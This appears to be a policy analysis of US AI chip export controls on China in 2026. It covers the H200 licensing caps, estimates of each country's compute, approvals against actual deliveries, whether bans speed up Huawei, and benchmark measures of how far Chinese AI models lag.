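For inference, the 4-bit column probably exaggerates the US advantage. A Hopper chip can store a model's weights as 4-bit numbers and convert them to 8-bit numbers for the calculations. This halves the data it must fetch from memory, usually the slowest step in generating text. Blackwell keeps a real advantage in processing long prompts, which depends more on arithmetic. IFP placed the true figure between the two columns, and it should move towards the 4-bit one as developers learn to use the format.

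### How many chips the 50% cap allows

IFP modelled unrestricted sales, but the January 2026 rule capped them at 50% of American sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, turned that percentage into a number:

1. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025.
2. About 85% of them went to American customers, or 1.7 million.
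3. Half of that is 850,000.
4. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more, for a total of 890,000.

CNAS counted only these two chips because they are the ones the 25% tariff covers. If officials licensed everything under the rule's performance limits, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million.

The first step is the weakest because Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model. CNAS took Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million Hopper chips and judged from the release date that 2 million were H200s. Other estimates were close. IFP put the limit at up to 1 million chips, and CFR put it at about 1 million H200s, with perhaps another million H100s.

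They disagreed more about how the cap compares with China's own production. CNAS put the cap at over twice China's 2026 production, CFR at two and a half times and IFP at about four times. The differences come almost entirely from their estimates of Chinese production. CNAS used 390,000 H200-equivalents, an average of two outside forecasts. If Huawei alone makes the equivalent of 950,000 H200s, the cap roughly equals a year of Chinese production, though many of Huawei's chips probably contain processors made in Taiwan.

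By ChinaTalk's count, all the American AI chips that China had legally bought from 2020 onwards came to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The January rule would allow nearly twice that, a comparison that doesn't depend on Huawei's output.

The policy would allow this only once, though, because the limit applies to total sales since a chip's launch. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), projected that the limit would rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter. That looks far too high, because Americans would have to buy 300,000 more of these chips every quarter to raise the limit that much, and IFP estimated that Nvidia made only 160,000 H100s and H200s in 2025. CNAS's expectation that the limit would barely rise is more convincing.

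Applying the same percentage to Blackwell would be a much bigger concession. IFP estimated that customers had installed 3.1 million Blackwells by the end of 2025. If 85% were American, half of those would be 1.3 million chips, with the computing power of about 3 million H200s. Sales in 2026 would raise the limit further.

### Counting what each country already has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%, nearly 14 times as much. Google alone owned a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips.

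Epoch AI counted chips by owner and left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to include both in April 2026:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

Its range for the total was 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The middle figure is about a seventh of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents. The smuggling entry may be low, since Epoch AI later estimated 660,000.

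Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate from the same month, 9 to 12 times, falls between these two ways of counting and is consistent with later figures. In October 2026, ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimated that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents, while China had about 1 million in Chinese-made chips and rented nearly another million. Adding the imported and smuggled chips from the April count brings China's total to about 3 million, about a tenth of the US total.

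China's total could easily be larger. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November rule on renting, estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's computing power. It also estimates that the rented clusters fit for frontier training total roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If those clusters are most of what China rents, China has about 6 million H100-equivalents in all, and the American lead is only 5 to 1. The article calls its numbers illustrative, but estimates that ChinaTalk published a month apart differ by a factor of two, which suggests that this ratio is known only roughly.

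### What a ratio cap would permit

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. A compute ratio cap that keeps the US lead at 9 to 1 or more would let China have up to 11.1 units (100 ÷ 9), so American companies could sell it 1.1. At 10 to 1, they could sell it nothing. At 8 to 1, China could have up to 12.5 units, so they could sell it 2.5.

With 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States, one unit is about 300,000 H200s. The table compares the policies on that scale and assumes that sales to China do not reduce the number of chips American buyers receive.

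| Policy | H200-equivalents China could buy | Resulting US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full embargo | 0 | 10 to 1 |
| SCALE Act, or any floor of 10 to 1 or above | 0 | 10 to 1 |
| Floor of 9 to 1 | 330,000 | 9 to 1 |
| Floor of 8 to 1 | 750,000 | 8 to 1 |
| January 2026 rule, H200 and MI325X only | 890,000 | 7.7 to 1 |
| January 2026 rule, every eligible chip | 2.3 million | 5.7 to 1 |

These leads look much less alarming than IFP's, mainly because they are calculated from the whole stock rather than one year's production. The January rule would also permit far fewer chips than IFP's scenarios, which had no cap.

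The amounts in the table depend heavily on the starting ratio, which Phillips-Robins and Tan think could be anywhere from 9 to 12. If it is 9, a floor of 9 to 1 permits no sales. If it is 12, China has only 8.3 units, and the same floor permits 2.8 more, or more than 800,000 H200s. If ChinaTalk's November model is right, China is already well over both limits that Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest.

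The cap looks stricter than the January rule in this table, but that might change, because a ratio cap is strict only while the actual ratio is close to the floor. CNAS says American computing power has been roughly tripling each year. If it tripled again to 90 million H100-equivalents, a floor of 9 to 1 would let China have 10 million. China now has about 3 million by the lower count, and might add 2 million in a year from its own factories, smuggling and renting. American companies could then sell China the equivalent of 5 million H200s, more than five times what CNAS calculated for the January rule.

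### Requests, approvals and deliveries in 2026

Exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These figures come from the licence record that Representative Brian Mast released on 19 November 2026, which covers December 2025 to May 2026.

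That is a little over a quarter. The requests may overstate demand, since a company that expects officials to cut its order has a reason to ask for more. But even half the requested number would be twice what CNAS thought the January rule allowed. On the table's measure, selling all 3.4 million would have cut the American lead from 10:1 to less than 5:1.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned those applications without acting on them.

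BIS spread the approvals across many buyers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD could sell similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi. So ByteDance and Tencent could each have bought about 150,000 chips. That is a large cluster, but smaller than Elon Musk's xAI data centre Colossus, which had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells running in mid-2025. CNAS's comparison of the whole Chinese allowance to nearly all of OpenAI's computing power is accurate as a total, but no single Chinese company would have received that much.

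The approved total almost exactly matches the ceiling CNAS predicted, partly by luck. CNAS's method allowed AMD only about 40,000 H200-equivalents, but the three AMD approvals come to about 225,000 chips, which would equal nearly 300,000 H200s if all were MI325Xs. Either AMD had sold many more MI325Xs in the United States than Epoch AI thought, or some of the licences covered a different chip, or BIS approved more than its own rule allowed.

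Very few of these chips reached China in the first half of the year. The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that no Chinese company had bought an H200 yet. He blamed Beijing's wish to steer investment to its own chipmakers. Nvidia had still delivered nothing by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

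Deliveries then picked up for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to October, The Straits Times reports. After the halt in November, Nvidia's sales forecast included no such sales.

#### How many chips is $2.4 billion?

Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it delivered, but the $2.4 billion in revenue allows a rough estimate. IAPS calculated that the 25% charge on 900,000 H200s would raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies total sales of $27 billion, or $30,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 H200s. The estimate rises to 96,000 at $25,000 a chip and falls to 69,000 at $35,000.

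The true number could be lower, because some of the revenue may have come from complete servers or from H20s, which are also Hopper products. It could be slightly higher if Nvidia made small deliveries before August or in early November. Any AMD deliveries would add to the total. A reasonable central estimate for Nvidia is about 80,000, roughly 9% of what BIS approved for both companies and just over 2% of what the companies had requested.

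This estimate fits the earlier report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, but not the same report's claim that 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, those chips would have cost $18 billion, over seven times the Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The Hong Kong figure is probably wrong, or refers to orders rather than chips.

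### What the forecasts missed

IFP's estimate of the American advantage in computing power without exports has held up well. The American total seems to have grown by about 15 million H100-equivalents between the end of 2025 and October 2026, a rate of about 18 million a year. That is about 19 times Huawei's 950,000, close to IFP's estimate of 21 to 1 at 8 bits. Epoch AI likewise expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia alone in 2026.

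The export scenarios were much further from what happened. IFP varied how many chips Chinese companies would buy, but wrongly assumed that Beijing would let them. Chinese companies did want the chips, as the requests show.

CNAS calculated what the rule allowed, not what China would buy. Within days of the rule, it had already described China's customs orders against H200s and official advice to buy them only when necessary. Quoting its figure as the effect of the policy is still misleading, because actual deliveries were about a tenth of that figure.

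There were obstacles besides Beijing. BIS left nearly three-quarters of the requested chips unapproved, and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* quotes Nvidia saying that its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Nvidia had also almost stopped making H200s before Trump allowed the sales, so it may have had few to ship quickly. Lutnick had a reason to blame Beijing, since his department was under attack over the approvals. But the long gap between approval and delivery is hard to explain without Chinese resistance.

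In practice, the January rule left China with little more computing power in 2026 than an embargo would have. The roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia delivered have about as much computing power as the chips Huawei produces in a month, and they reduce a US lead of 10:1 to about 9.7:1.

Most of the approved chips seem never to have shipped. If the licences are still valid, Nvidia could quickly ship several hundred thousand H200s with Beijing's approval and without a new decision in Washington. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily prevent this if its final text keeps the clause cancelling existing licences.

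## Whether withholding US chips speeds up China's own chip industry

Huawei and its Chinese rivals sell far more AI chips than they did in 2022, and better ones. Opponents of the US controls often take this as proof that the controls backfired. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that they helped convince Chinese officials and companies to become self-sufficient, and that the likely result is a stronger competitor. (Daniel Castro is president of ITIF, the think tank that argues for selling China the H200.)

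China's progress in chips since 2022 isn't enough to show that withholding US chips sped up its industry. That claim is true only if Chinese chips improved faster than they would have with American chips on sale. The choice between an embargo and a threshold depends more narrowly on whether sales from now on would slow Huawei down. The controls may have set off a Chinese effort that no number of H200 sales would now reverse.

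### No second China

Researchers can't compare China with a similar country that could still buy every American chip, because there isn't one. Comparing China before and after the US export rule of October 2022 doesn't work well either, since too much else changed. The rule restricted the tools for making chips as well as AI chips themselves. ChatGPT came out the following month and set off a worldwide rush for AI chips, so Chinese makers would have sold more of them under almost any US policy.

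*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns against using anecdotes to determine what would have happened without export controls. It discusses solar panels and electric cars, two industries in which China rose without export controls prompting it. Those cases suggest that China can displace foreign suppliers even when it can still buy their products, but they don't rule out that export controls speed up the process.

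### Market share before and after the controls

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen, but Jensen Huang exaggerates when he says, in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that it has gone from 95% to zero. The table gives estimates from Bernstein and two market research firms, TrendForce and IDC. The 2024 and 2025 estimates come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* and ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. The 2026 estimates come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and 莊's *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*.

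| Period | Estimate by | Measure | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bernstein | Probably sales value | 66% | about 22% |
| 2025 | Bernstein | Sales value | 40% | 40% |
| 2025 | TrendForce | Chips shipped | 55% | 20% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | Chips shipped | 34% | 28% |
| 2026 | Bernstein | Sales value | 8% | 50% |

The two estimates for 2026 are hard to reconcile. Bernstein puts Nvidia's sales for the year at about $2 billion, while IDC counts 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first six months. That implies less than $3,000 a chip, even if Nvidia sold nothing in the second half. Yet CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* describes a large order that implies a sticker price of nearly $12,000 for the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow. So the two firms must be counting different chips. Bernstein's figure covers only lawful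 shipments, and IDC may have included chips that arrived unofficially.

Cambricon is a simpler before-and-after case because it sells little besides AI chips. Its revenue was about 730 million yuan ($108 million) in 2022, slightly less in 2023 and about 1.2 billion yuan in 2024. Bernstein puts its 2026 sales at $2.1 billion. Chinese companies could lawfully buy the fast H800 until October 2023, and Cambricon's growth began after that. This timing is fairly consistent with the claim that withholding US chips backfires, but it is also consistent with the worldwide AI boom.

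TrendForce expects the shift to continue. In June 2026, it predicted that Chinese suppliers would take about 79% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 66% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). That total includes 23% for processors that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. By August, TrendForce was predicting that Chinese AI chips would capture 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware.

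#### Share is the wrong measure

An export ban can raise Chinese chipmakers' share of the Chinese market even if they sell no more chips. Suppose Chinese makers sell 40 chips in China and foreign makers sell 60. If a ban cuts foreign sales to 5, the Chinese makers' share rises from 40% to 89%, but they still sell 40 chips, and buyers in China get 55 fewer in total.

Something like this has happened in China, though Chinese output has also grown. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. IDC found that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers it tracks had increased shipments. Over the same period, Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44%, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's increase made up for at most about half of that drop.

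莊 reports Bernstein's estimate that Chinese makers can meet only 39% of Chinese chip demand in 2026. Bernstein expects them to meet all of it by 2028. For now, Huawei doesn't have enough chips to sell, so extra customers don't help it much.

The same point applies to the closest thing to a published forecast of both policies. In January 2026, Bernstein predicted that Huawei would take 55–60% of the market if the H200 stayed out and 45–48% if it came in. Huawei's share would be about a fifth smaller with the H200 in the market, but it could sell just as many chips if H200 sales made the whole market about a quarter larger.

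### Signs of greater effort

A ban could still help Huawei over several years by giving it profits to invest and customers who adapt their software to its chips. There is some evidence of both investment and software adaptation.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, while total investment in chips dipped slightly. This suggests a serious push to build factories. But it isn't good evidence about the effect of withholding Nvidia's chips, because chipmakers that fear losing access to foreign tools have reason to stock up whether or not Nvidia's chips are on sale.

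Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about making advanced chips in China had eased. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies working toward over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told The Cipher Brief that this date wasn't credible for the chips that train AI. China had already aimed, in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, to supply 70% of its own core components and materials by 2025.

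The best evidence concerns software. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 after optimising it for Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software. It gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, Tom's Hardware reports, and Alibaba and Tencent were offering V4 on their cloud services within hours of its release. Supporters of chip sales worry about this kind of move away from Nvidia's CUDA software. But by then Washington was already licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and Beijing was restricting them, so US denial can't be the whole explanation.

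### A drive that began in 2014

China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published Made in China 2025 a year later. Beijing also tried to buy chipmaking capability it lacked. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recounts that two Chinese companies offered to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild in 2015, and that a state-run fund tried to buy another, Lattice, in 2017. Both deals failed because of US government reviews of foreign takeovers.

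American restrictions then gave Chinese companies a reason to worry about supplies, years before the AI chip rule. In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker. The ban stopped most of ZTE's business until the government lifted it that summer. In May 2019 the government put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that can receive American technology only under licence. According to CSIS, the original aim was to punish Huawei for breaking sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation.

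Huawei's research spending was rising quickly before the US put the company on its Entity List in 2019. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that it rose 70% in three years, from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018. Spending jumped to 131.6 billion in 2019, then grew by only 23% over the next three years, to 161.5 billion. Huawei's sales had fallen by then, so research took up a larger share of its revenue. These totals cover phones and telecoms as well as chips, but they suggest that Huawei's effort to develop its own technology began before 2022.

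This history weakens the claim that the AI chip bans created China's determination. It doesn't rule out that US pressure in general speeds up China's chip industry, since the actions against ZTE and Huawei were US pressure too. Defenders of the bans also have to account for Nvidia's share of the market, which was still about 95% after eight years of Chinese state funding with American chips freely on sale. That market was much smaller then, though, and Chinese companies had less reason to compete for it.

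### What earlier controls did to Chinese companies

An earlier US rule gives economists a better comparison. In 2006 the US government proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 categories, and the rule took effect in 2007 with the remaining 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had been importing the restricted goods with those that had been importing only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

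The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90% relative to the comparison group, and purchases from other countries didn't make up the loss. These companies then raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the related technologies.

That last result matters most here because Huawei and Cambricon are in the same position as those suppliers. But the 361% increase was from a very low base, and meant only about 0.07 more patents a year for each supplier, or roughly one more for every 14 suppliers.

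The officials considered military usefulness and whether other countries sold the same goods when they chose the 18 exempt categories, and these factors could also affect how much Chinese companies innovate. When Liu and colleagues matched similar companies more closely, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. They also leave open whether the new patents led to better products.

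Studies of the Entity List give less support to the claim that restrictions speed up China's own industry. A 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, *Technological Decoupling?*, found that Chinese companies produced fewer and worse patents after they were put on the list. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant rise in research spending at companies on the list. Some earlier studies had reported a rise relative to the companies' assets, but Hayakawa and Yang found that the assets had shrunk.

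The results conflict less than they seem to. Listing a company cuts it off from many technologies and discourages Americans from working with it, whereas the 2007 rule withheld particular goods from a whole country. An AI chip ban is closer to the 2007 rule. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found among suppliers. Withholding chips therefore probably makes Chinese chip designers try harder, but more patents would not necessarily mean that China can manufacture more chips.

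### Chip bans and tool bans

Much of the argument goes wrong because people treat bans on chips and bans on chipmaking tools as one policy. A chip ban removes Huawei's strongest competitor, Nvidia, but does nothing directly to stop Huawei making chips. A tool ban does limit how many chips Huawei can get made, and Chinese customers still want Nvidia's.

| | Foreign tools on sale | Foreign tools withheld |
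|---|---|---|
| **US chips on sale** | Huawei can expand but has to compete with Nvidia | Huawei can't easily expand and has to compete with Nvidia |
| **US chips withheld** | Huawei has a protected market and can expand to fill it | Huawei has a protected market but can't easily fill it |

Huawei benefits most when the US withholds chips but China can still buy chipmaking tools (bottom left). Since late 2023, US policy has mostly been closer to restricting both (bottom right), though gaps in the tool controls have let China keep buying some tools.

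AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) tries to estimate the effect of the bans on chipmaking tools alone. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, hadn't blocked the sale. According to the article, SMIC would then have bought many more and probably become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. This is a guess, since SMIC would still have had to master the machines, but it's hard to dispute that they would have helped it. The article adds that Chinese companies still want American chips partly because SMIC can't make enough Chinese ones. Tool bans have therefore probably done more than chip sales to keep China dependent on American chips.

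Opponents of controls often blame chip bans for things that other measures caused. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls led China to push harder for self-sufficiency. It cites a Huawei phone with 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones, and the memory maker CXMT's rise from almost nothing to 5% of the world market. Chinese companies' inability to buy Nvidia's AI chips caused neither of these. The phone is much better evidence about the effects of the 2019 action against Huawei.

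Huawei's low output comes from limits on chipmaking tools and memory, so defenders of chip bans make the reverse mistake when they cite it as proof that the bans work.

Tool bans may also cause more substitution than chip bans. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the main effect of the controls has been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and products. This is plausible for equipment, because a factory that can buy a proven foreign machine has little reason to risk its output on a new Chinese one, and Chinese toolmakers therefore had trouble getting the practice they needed. Huawei has no such trouble finding customers for its chips. A tool ban therefore holds back Chinese chips now but helps Chinese toolmakers in the longer term.

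### Beijing's answer to the H20

If selling US chips to China keeps it dependent on them, Chinese purchases should recover when the US government allows sales again. It has done so twice since 2022, and both times the Chinese government obstructed the purchases.

In July 2025, the month the H20 went back on sale, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, which Nvidia denied existed. Beijing then told companies to stop buying it. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, and thousands of finished dies were left at a packaging company. The security complaint may have been sincere, a bargaining move or a pretext for protecting Huawei, and the available evidence isn't enough to tell which.

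### The debate in China

The H200 was harder to refuse because no Chinese chip matched it. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* surveys what Chinese state media and commentators close to policy wrote about buying it.

The argument for buying American chips is that China has the engineers and the uses for AI but too little computing power. Even *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview acknowledging that the American chips available to China were inadequate for the largest models. *Securities Times* reported that Nvidia's H100 and H200 were still the preferred chips for heavy training. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the chips.

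Wang and Delach found four arguments for refusing:

- **Unreliable supply.** Washington had stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025. *Economic Daily* wrote that a temporary loosening couldn't repair the lost trust.
- **Crowding out.** Chinese chipmakers need customers, experience of running large systems and feedback from users, and American chips would take these away just as they were becoming available.
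- **Security.** Foreign chips might allow spying or remote shutdown.
- **Lock-in.** Developers who build on CUDA find it expensive to leave.

The second and fourth reasons assume, like the American case for selling, that sales slow Huawei down. Lutnick hoped that Chinese developers would get addicted to American technology, and Chinese commentators fear that they will. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, the risk that H200s will crowd out its sales is a weak reason to refuse them. Lock-in is a stronger reason, because even when chips are scarce, developers who spend time on American technology have less time for Huawei's.

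State media also write partly for readers in Washington, and the government had a reason to look less eager than it was, so its actions are better evidence than what its newspapers print.

### How Beijing rationed the H200

In December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings about Nvidia's H200 chip and considered making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200 order, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that China's industry ministry and its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for.

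In January, Beijing authorised those three companies to buy about 400,000 chips, but no orders followed. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that by May, Washington had licensed ten Chinese companies, but they had pulled back from buying after guidance from Beijing. Unspecified changes on the American side had reportedly prompted the guidance. Chinese officials also worried that someone might tamper with the chips as they passed through the United States.

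Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in July. Officials told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, CNA reports. They wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and the planning agency was still approving each purchase separately.

The agency steered most of the remaining allowance, up to 100,000 chips a company, to Hong Kong. This came close to a refusal, because all of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581 megawatts of capacity. Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware calculates that running them would take about 625 megawatts. If Nvidia still owned those chips, that would help explain why its revenue doesn't reflect the 600,000 that Reuters' sources said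 were in Hong Kong in November.

China had already largely refused delivery of Nvidia's H200 chips by the time Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Both episodes are strong evidence against the idea that Washington can make China dependent on US chips again simply by allowing sales. Under the H200 terms, which were close to what Phillips-Robins had predicted, Beijing allowed American chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and tried to keep inference for Chinese suppliers.

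But Beijing made these choices after Washington had cut off the A100, the H800 and, for a time, the H20. Beijing might have kept letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, as it did before 2022, if they had never lost access. The H200 also came with a 25% charge, inspections in the United States and a debate there about banning it again. Neither episode therefore shows what steady sales on ordinary terms would have done, or whether several years of them might still change Beijing's policy.

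Chinese companies, unlike their government, still seem keen to buy from Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of the weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year. If Beijing lets those cards in, the forecast that Chinese chipmakers will supply 90% of the market will be far too high.

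## Whether chip shortages have slowed China's leading AI models

Chinese companies want far more Nvidia chips than they can get, but they may want many of them just to serve more customers. The case for an embargo depends on the stronger claim that the shortage slows the best Chinese models. Opponents of the controls doubt this, pointing out that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, have come within months of the best American ones after four years of restrictions.

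### Where a lab's chips go

An AI lab uses computing power for experiments, final training runs and serving users. In experiments, researchers train many small models to find out which designs and data work. The final run produces the model the lab releases, and serving that model takes chips for as long as people use it.

With fewer chips for experiments, researchers test fewer ideas and discover mistakes later. If chips are short for the final training run, the lab has to make the model smaller, use less data or wait longer. If it lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants the model, it must limit use or raise prices, and it loses revenue that could have paid for research.

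DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, a sum that covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Many people concluded from the figure that frontier AI no longer needed many chips. According to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, the company used 2,048 H800 chips for nearly 2.8 million chip-hours, which works out at eight weeks and $2 an hour for each chip. By May 2026, DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 such chips, enough to repeat the V3 run in under six days, but its founder still says that it is badly short of chips.

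Pretraining, the long run that builds a model's basic abilities, also takes a shrinking share of a lab's chips. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks, rose from 5% to 55% over the same period. The price of one pretraining run therefore indicates even less about a lab's needs than it did in 2024.

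### How far behind Chinese models are

To measure the gap, researchers give American and Chinese models the same tests and convert the difference in scores into time. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this with 35 models and 16 sets of tests. It borrowed a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

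P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale where every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

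DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the result. But it chose its tests in advance, and two of them weren't public, which makes them hard for a developer to train for. V4 did much worse than GPT-5.5 on those two.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts back to the last time the best American model scored no higher. (It treats scores within one point as equal.)

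| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | By July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

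The last row comes from NDTV. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the second row roughly compares the two countries.

Part of the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates comes from where the count starts. CAISI counts eight months from the release of GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, though, GPT-5 stayed level with the American frontier until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. V4 was five months behind if the count starts then.

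#### A shorter lag but not a smaller gap

China's lag in months has shrunk since the early years of the export controls. In Epoch AI's index, which begins in 2023, the lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

But each month of lag now represents a larger gap in ability than it did in May 2024. Epoch AI finds that the American frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training gained 6 points a year. At that slower rate, the 14-month lag of May 2024 equals about 7 points, while the four-month lag of early 2026 averaged 8 points. Chinese developers have therefore roughly kept pace with a faster-moving frontier but haven't closed the gap in ability.

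Percentage gaps on leaderboards look much smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% in September, down from 15% earlier in the year. The estimate compares two scores on one leaderboard, 81.1 and 83.4. Such gaps shrink when both countries' models pass most of the tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but V4 solved 32% of the hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

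#### Kimi K3 and after

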